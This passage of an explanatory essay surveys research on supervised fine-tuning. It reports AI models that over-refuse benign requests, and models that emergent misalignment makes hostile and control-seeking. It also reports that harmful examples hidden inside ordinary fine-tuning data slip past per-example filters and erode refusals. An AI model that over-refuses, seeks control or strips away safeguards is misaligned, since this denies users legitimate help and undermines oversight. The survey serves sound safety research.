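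To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated refusal demonstrations into parts, such as the statement of refusal and the reason for it, and trained models on different combinations, including the reasons alone. These changes had a negligible effect on six tests of general ability.

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) comes close to the adjustable refusals that OpenAI wanted in 2022. The model learns special tokens that stand for refusing or responding, and after training, a developer can control how readily it produces them. With a separate token for each category of refusal, the model refused over 5% fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, while its refusals of unsafe ones fell by only about 0.5%.

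How often current models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four commercial models, and each refused less than 0.5% overall. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. GPT-4o had the highest rate, mostly because it refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. On biological research, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, but the rate is much too high to be due to chance. On the full set, which also included more sensitive prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Framing made a large difference for some models, with Amazon Nova Pro's rate rising from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

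A high refusal rate can now come from the provider's filter as well as from the model's training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that a model writes from requests that the filter blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the model's apparent overcaution. The measured rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For GPT-5 mini, it was 32.8% when any response that opened with a stock refusal phrase counted as a refusal, but 20.9% when judges considered the whole response, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered.

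The same work found that current models refuse very little on the older tests of overcaution, so those tests show little difference between models. Newer tests are harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts and adds conversations in which only the earlier messages show that a request is harmless.

### Why learned refusals can be fragile

A safety-trained model may also start complying with requests it used to refuse when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. According to An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, a small number of harmful examples can be enough to cause this, and other researchers have seen refusals weaken somewhat even when the new data was entirely harmless.

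One reason seems to be that the training mostly changes how a response begins. An and colleagues compared a model that refuses with a copy that no longer refused. The two models' predictions for the text of harmful responses differed mostly in the first few tokens and were much the same after that. This is consistent with the experiment on Olmo, in which tiny changes to a response's opening greatly changed how often the response was harmful.

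It also helps explain why so little data can weaken a model's refusals. In a model that refuses, the opening of a compliant response is very unlikely, so ordinary SFT makes large updates to raise its probability. Harmless data may have the same effect to a lesser degree, since nearly every example begins by complying.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen the customers' data first. But An and colleagues found that filters that judge each example as a whole missed much more of the harmful content when it was only part of an otherwise ordinary example.

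Their repair works on single tokens. During fine-tuning, they consult two frozen models, one that refuses reliably and one that doesn't. Let $p_t$ and $n_t$ be the probabilities that these two models give to the next token of the training response. With the settings they recommend, the weight on that token's update comes out at roughly

$$w_t \approx \min\left(1,\; \frac{2p_t}{p_t+n_t}\right)$$

If both models find the token equally likely, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If the safe model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.30, the weight is about 0.06, so the new model learns almost nothing from it. An and colleagues report that this preserved refusals in their tests while letting the model learn its new task. A drawback is that the developer has to build and keep a harmful model to use this method.

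Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has withstood retraining better than teaching the model to refuse, as in the experiment on biological threats. A model taught to refuse still has the knowledge, so later training can restore access to it without teaching it again.

### When narrow training data changes a model broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a problem they named *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes that it didn't disclose to the user, and the model began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

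*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals. These models misbehaved without being asked to, whereas a model that has stopped refusing does harm only when asked. Their misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

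Betley and colleagues' most informative experiment was a control that used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The new requests changed the kind of person who would write that code, from someone willing to sabotage a stranger's program to a teacher.

One explanation builds on this by supposing that a model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing. A series of quietly harmful answers would then make a malicious or careless writer more likely, and such a writer would behave badly on other subjects too. This would be the opposite of the effect PALMS reported. The rival explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of optimization, because some of the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

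*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the two in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers identified a small set of internal directions, present before the harmful fine-tuning, that seemed to represent the writer's character. Removing these directions from the model's internal activity throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the parameter updates made almost no difference, which counts against the by-product explanation.

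I find this fairly convincing for that one model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still calls the question open, because the supporters of each explanation have tested it with different models, data and training methods.

Researchers also disagree on how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with over 200 billion parameters. But the Qwen model above has only 14 billion, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Differences in training data and in the choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour is broad, but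 that some questions bring out much more of it than others.

A single demonstration may not reveal that a dataset is harmful. A reviewer who sees one overconfident investment tip, or one program with a common flaw, would probably mark it as poor work rather than as dangerous. Checking only the responses also can't separate harmful data from harmless data, because the responses in the security-course experiment were identical in both.

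Testing the model during training may therefore reveal problems that reviewing the data does not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. Stopping training early prevented the broader misbehavior in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. For commercial models that customers can fine-tune but not inspect during training, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

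## Did demonstrations make models more truthful?

Demonstrations alone made GPT-3 state fewer falsehoods, but on general questions it mostly replaced them with answers that told the reader little. Demonstrations helped much more on tasks where the facts were in the prompt. Some researchers argue that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up, because the people who write them know things the model doesn't.

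### TruthfulQA after tuning

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. Their main prompt began with six example questions and answers, so even GPT-3 had a clear cue to answer. They used specially trained models to grade the answers, which may be why GPT-3's scores differ somewhat from those Lin and colleagues reported.

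For the 175-billion-parameter models, the share of true answers rose from 28% for GPT-3 to 52% for the SFT model and 71% for InstructGPT. But TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so it matters how many of these answers were also informative:

| Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT model | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
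| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

Training on demonstrations cut the share of false answers by 23 percentage points. The share of uninformative answers rose by 21 points, while the share of true and informative answers rose by only 2. Someone asking about a medicine may well be better off with no answer than with a false one, but the SFT model was hardly more useful as a source of facts.

The SFT model gave even less informative answers when the prompt also told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Its share of true answers rose to 85%, the highest of the three models, but its share of answers that were both true and informative fell to 21%, the lowest. The same instruction also cut InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers from 69% to 32%.

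Demonstrations changed TruthfulQA results only slightly. OpenAI's announcement gave one score per method, with all model sizes combined: 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 for SFT and 0.413 for InstructGPT. By that measure, the SFT models were slightly less truthful than GPT-3. In the paper's detailed results, they gave true and informative answers more often than GPT-3 in eight of nine combinations of size and prompt, but the average gain was only about 4 points.

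### Tasks with a supplied text

A *hallucination* is a statement by a model that neither the given text nor fact supports. Hallucinations are easiest to identify when the prompt supplies all the facts, as when a customer asks for a summary of an article. Ouyang and colleagues report that on such tasks, labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The paper shows the SFT models' hallucination rate in a chart but doesn't state it in the text. OpenAI's announcement gives the rates for all model sizes combined as 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Its InstructGPT figure is lower than the paper's, perhaps because the two grouped the models differently. By the announcement's figures, demonstrations alone cut the hallucination rate by about four fifths, and the models with RLHF hallucinated more than the SFT models did.

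The SFT models' short responses may have helped, since a one-sentence summary has little room for invented details. RLHF may have encouraged fuller responses, as it seems to have done in text-davinci-003. The content of the demonstrations probably helped too. A labeler summarizing an article uses only what it contains, and the model can see the same article, so these demonstrations teach it to rely on the text.

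### Questions with a false premise

Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a mock dialogue in which eating socks lets you taste enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It then offered other theories and added that no hard evidence supported any of them, but it never said that people shouldn't eat socks.

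The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate a weakness. They suspect that few of their training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to reject one. Their instructions for the final evaluation did cover false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." The model made almost exactly this mistake in its answer about socks.

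The researchers attributed the hedging to their labeling instructions. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, followed by a list of the factors involved. The researchers thought that collecting prompts designed to expose both failures would greatly reduce them.

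### Schulman's argument that imitation teaches invention

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, gave a more general reason for doubt in an April 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for using that store. If the genre of Star Wars is already in the store, a demonstration that answers "sci-fi" trains the model to report stored facts. If the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo is missing, a demonstration that correctly answers "Solo" may train the model to produce a plausible title whether or not the answer is in the store.

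Conversely, if a labeler writes "I don't know" in answer to a question the model could have answered, the model can learn to withhold knowledge. Leo Gao had described both problems in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* and warned that the first "fails silently", because nothing in the output shows that the model was guessing.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that labelers answer correctly when they know the answer and otherwise write "I don't know". They know 90% of the answers that the model knows and 70% of those that it doesn't. Suppose also that the model can tell which questions it knows, and that it has ten equally plausible guesses for each of the others. To minimize its loss, it must decline as often as the labelers did on each kind of question:

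| Question | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The model doesn't know the answer | 7% | 63% | 30% |

An honest model would answer every familiar question and decline every unfamiliar one. This model declines based on what the labelers knew, which it has no access to. Better-informed labelers would make its guessing worse. If they knew every answer, the model would never decline, and 90% of its answers to unfamiliar questions would be wrong.

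Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on the argument and concluded that truthful models need some form of reinforcement learning, which discourages guessing by giving wrong guesses low scores. But a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so Goldberg suggested starting with demonstrations that include the phrase. Schulman similarly wanted demonstrations to show a model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He also acknowledged that RLHF rewards answers that labelers find convincing, whether or not the answers are true.

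One reader of the essay objected that the SFT models hallucinated less than InstructGPT. Another replied that this was true only of the largest models, and by a small margin. OpenAI's figures, which combine the three model sizes, make that reply unlikely to be right. If each size counted equally and the SFT models did no better at the two smaller sizes, they would need a lead of at least 28 points at the largest size to produce the combined figures.

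The first reader was right about the numbers, but they don't refute Schulman's argument because they come from tasks with a supplied text, where the labeler and the model have the same facts. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. Demonstrations helped least on TruthfulQA, which asks such questions.

Other readers raised a better objection. Fine-tuning normally changes all of a model's parameters, so the model might learn that the film is called "Solo", as it would have in pretraining. Researchers can test whether it learns the fact or a habit of guessing.

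### Training on facts that a model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first had to work out what a model knew. They took short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as who founded an organization or where a place is, and put each one to Google's PaLM 2-S base model with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

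- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right every time.
- **Maybe known:** it was right some of the time.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right.

They fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned more of the unknown facts.

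The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on a single category, both at the best point and after 50 epochs, when the model had learned every training example:

| Training facts | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
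| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly.

The damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this equation to their results:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

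$K$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $U$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. When half the set is known facts and half is unknown, learning all the known facts and none of the unknown ones gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well gives 36.4%. In the actual run, accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

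Sets with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, but this does not fully explain their lower scores, because the model did much better after long training when the researchers removed the unknown facts without replacing them. The harm also spread to types of question missing from the training data. For example, learning where a place is could make the model worse at naming who founded something else.

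This may apply to OpenAI's models, though nobody has tested it on them. The SFT model went through the demonstrations many more times than InstructGPT did. If the demonstrations contained facts that GPT-3 didn't know, the SFT model had many more chances to learn them, and some of InstructGPT's advantage on TruthfulQA could come from this difference rather than from RLHF.

The experiment has two main limits. First, it used one model and very short answers, so the results might differ for long responses. Second, every training example had a factual answer, so a lower score might mean either that the model had begun to guess or that it had forgotten facts. Schulman's argument is about guessing. The most direct support for it that Gekhman and colleagues cite comes from Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to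 unfamiliar examples in its training data, as the invented example above predicts.

### A habit of guessing, or damage to stored facts?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these explanations. They first reproduced the main result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When they trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when they trained only on known facts.

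They then trained models on facts about made-up places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model could make mistakes about real cities like Milan. If training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing, the codes should have done about as much harm as the realistic names.

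Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts that the model represents similarly. This resembles the earlier example, where training on the capital of Peru also made "Lima" more likely as the capital of Chile. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes other research that found a similar effect, with models becoming more likely to give newly learned answers even in irrelevant contexts.

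The result is strong evidence that interference happens but weaker evidence against Schulman's view. A habit of guessing about strange codes might not carry over to questions about real cities, for the same reason that the codes caused little interference. Kaplan and colleagues also define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Their test therefore excludes questions that the model could never answer, which were Schulman's main concern.

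### Pretraining statistics and grading

Base models make up facts before any fine-tuning on demonstrations, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem mainly to pretraining and to how developers grade models.

Their argument about pretraining concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you work out another person's. They proved that, for such facts, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the *singleton rate*, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is a good indication of how many never appear at all, and this way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing.

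The proof assumes that the model is *calibrated*, which here means roughly that the total probability it gives to its more likely statements is neither too high nor too low. Pretraining encourages calibration. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid errors, but it would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, and that later training could remove them.

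They think it often fails to because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average by answering only if

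$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which means } p>t.$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should output "I don't know" instead.

The argument about grading is more convincing for recent models than for those of 2022, because OpenAI chose its SFT models that year by reward model score, not by accuracy on such tests. The grading argument is also compatible with Schulman's. Pretraining doesn't teach a model every fact, and demonstrations may teach it to answer anyway, while accuracy scores give developers little reason to correct this. Common misconceptions are a separate problem because the training text itself is wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces those errors.

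### Fitting demonstrations to what the model knows

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or to remove unknown facts from the data. Both avoided most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Training on "maybe known" facts instead of "highly known" ones raised accuracy on test questions about "maybe known" facts from 60.1% to 69.9% and hardly affected accuracy on the rest. Demonstrations seem to help a model use knowledge that it could previously retrieve only some of the time.

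A developer can also keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the half-and-half set. At the best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered all of them and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. A test that counts only right answers would rank the more honest model lower, the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

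Labelers can't easily do this because they don't know what a model knows, which changes with every new base model. Someone has to test the model first, and generating 170 answers per question takes a lot of compute. Testing is also harder for long responses, which may mix known and unknown facts. Still, Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta aligned the instruction data for its Llama 3 models with their pretraining knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained on responses written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on responses from a pretrained model alone. The responses written with retrieved documents probably contained more facts new to the model.

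Kaplan and colleagues instead changed the training. One method updates only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and freezes the rest. In the test with 16,000 facts, the model learned to answer questions but picked up only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on other well-known facts. Another method, *self-distillation*, lets the model learn new facts. The developer trains the model briefly on known facts, freezes a copy, and then continues training on all the data with a penalty for predictions that differ from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

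The researchers also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The middle column gives how often another model preferred its responses in a standard comparison called AlpacaEval, and the last gives its accuracy on facts held back from training:

| Training | Preferred responses | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
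| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with the base model, much less than in the experiments with many unknown facts. But accuracy had first risen during training, to as much as 86.9%, so ordinary SFT ended about 7 points below its peak. Self-distillation kept most of that gain without making the responses less helpful, and it didn't require removing any demonstrations.

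## Do demonstrations teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A few thousand demonstrations covering everyday requests mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. On a single kind of task, such as mathematics, a model's accuracy keeps rising as the number of examples grows, but it is harder to tell whether the model has gained a new ability or just uses an old one more reliably.

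In January 2022, OpenAI suggested that its instruction training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts could not easily bring out. It reasoned that training with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining left little room to teach anything new. The remark covered the whole procedure, including RLHF. Training on demonstrations alone used about 0.13% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, so the argument is stronger for that step. The argument is still rough, because a small amount of fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, as it eventually did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

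### LIMA's 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

One of these claims can be true without the other. For example, pretraining might supply nearly all of a model's knowledge, but the model might still need many examples to use it well.

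Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples with no RLHF:

| Source | Examples | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 tokens |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 tokens |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 tokens |
| Reddit's forum for story prompts | 150 | 274 tokens |
| An expanded version of Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 tokens |
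| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 tokens |

The researchers took highly rated Stack Exchange answers and dropped any that were too short or too long, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers, because they wanted the style of a helpful assistant. They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it.

Although the dataset has only 1,000 examples, its responses total about 685,000 tokens on these averages, more than the roughly 550,000 in OpenAI's 12,725 training demonstrations. The wikiHow articles supplied over half of the 685,000 tokens.

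Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response to be as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

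The Alpaca comparison is the most informative because LIMA and Alpaca started from the same base model. Text-davinci-003 had RLHF but also a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it can't show that RLHF is unnecessary. The test also somewhat favored LIMA. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these members had been in contact with the people who wrote the training prompts.

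Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grades stayed flat with up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average by about half a point. A model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples also scored significantly higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers take this as evidence that variety helps, though they note that the two sites differ in other ways.

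The flat grades are weaker evidence than they appear, because under the grading instructions a response earned a 6 by using headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make its information easier to read. A model could learn to do that from a few examples, and its grade could then rise no further even if more data were still making it more accurate.

An experiment with conversations gives the hypothesis stronger support. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model how conversations work, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

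### Comparing models token by token

If tuning only changes style, a tuned model and its base should agree on most tokens. To test this, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write a response by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

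Over 1,000 prompts, the tuned model's token was also the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", which set the tone of a response or begin a refusal. Tokens that carried facts mostly matched. In an answer about dog breeds, for example, both models favoured "Chihuahua". The differences shrank as a response went on.

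One of the three tuned models studied, Llama-2-Chat, had also been trained with RLHF, but the other two, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results.

A high rate of agreement between the base and tuned models is less impressive than it sounds, because two competent models will agree on most of any text. Much of it is predictable from grammar and the words just before. The base model also received the tuned model's earlier tokens at every step, which indicated what kind of document it was continuing. Generating on its own, it would soon diverge from the tuned model's response. If agreement at each token were independent, a 77.7% agreement rate would give about an 8% chance (0.777¹⁰) of matching ten tokens in a row.

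Hewitt, Liu and colleagues make a similar objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), using an analogy from chess. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Three examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, contains a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with polished answers. The answers open in a friendly way, list numbered points and close with a summary.

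GPT-4 graded the responses on five qualities and ChatGPT graded their safety, all from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat model. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

Style clearly influenced these grades. With ordinary examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B averaged a grade of only 3.18 and wrote 87 words per response, compared with 200 words with URIAL. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that developers may still need tuning for mathematics, programming and systems that take actions.

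Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test that scores a first answer and then a reply to a follow-up, each out of 10:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
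| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL beat the tuned models only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The newer tuned models did much better than URIAL. Many of them had RLHF or similar training as well as demonstrations, so we can't tell from the gap what demonstrations alone added.

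When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost equally on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

They also found that part of URIAL's success came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues had always picked the most likely token and penalized repetition. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples in its prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. For this model, much of the apparent effect of the examples came from settings that kept it from rambling.

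### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues went further and removed the instructions, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on only LIMA's responses, each preceded by an empty user message. They then had a language model compare each model's outputs with those of a copy trained on the full instruction-response pairs, and adjusted the results for length.

They also tried training on one narrow task at a time:

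| Training data | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

So most of what a model gained from LIMA did not depend on seeing instructions. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instruction, but removing these restatements barely changed OLMo's result.

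The researchers' explanation is that a base model already connects requests with suitable responses but gives all such responses a low probability. To test this, they paired instructions at random and checked whether the base model satisfied

$$p(\text{right response}\mid\text{instruction}) > p(\text{another instruction's response}\mid\text{instruction})$$

The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. Tuning had not improved the matching at all.

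An example with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose a base model gives the right response a probability of 1%, a response to some other request 0.01%, and all other text, such as another request, 98.99%. Training on responses alone can't favour the right response over the wrong one, so suppose it multiplies the weight of both by 1,000. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%, the right response has about 90%, the wrong one about 1% and all other text about 9%.

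Models trained on a single narrow task gave more surprising results. A model trained only on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics did too, though it still ended with the marker that introduces a final answer. It used the full mathematics format only for requests that resembled its training problems. The chess model was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

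Finally, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules, without changing the model's parameters. The rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage words the model has already used, and raise or lower 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Llama 2 7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

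These rules correct known faults in base models. Jozdien, replying to the forum question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023) about GPT-3 and InstructGPT, showed base GPT-3 following instructions after a very simple prompt. After a few lines, however, the model began repeating itself and making up new questions.

This is strong evidence that a base model can already match responses to requests. But a model that wins 24% of the time is still much worse than one trained on 1,000 proper examples, so the result doesn't show that demonstrations are unnecessary. The pretraining data also matters. Llama 2's may have included instructions with responses, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and OLMo behaved similarly.

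### Style without knowledge

If tuning mainly teaches style, a weak model should be able to sound like a strong one without gaining its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

The models quickly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% afterwards. A second response from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better.

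The models' knowledge did not improve. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the model explained a machine learning technique in the same confident, well-organized way as ChatGPT, but its answer was completely wrong. The raters were not experts and could easily miss such errors.

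This result counts against the idea that a modest set of good responses can make one model as capable as another. It also makes LIMA's human ratings look less reliable, because they too came from crowd workers comparing two responses side by side. But it supports the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, as Gudibande and colleagues also conclude. They found that a larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data.

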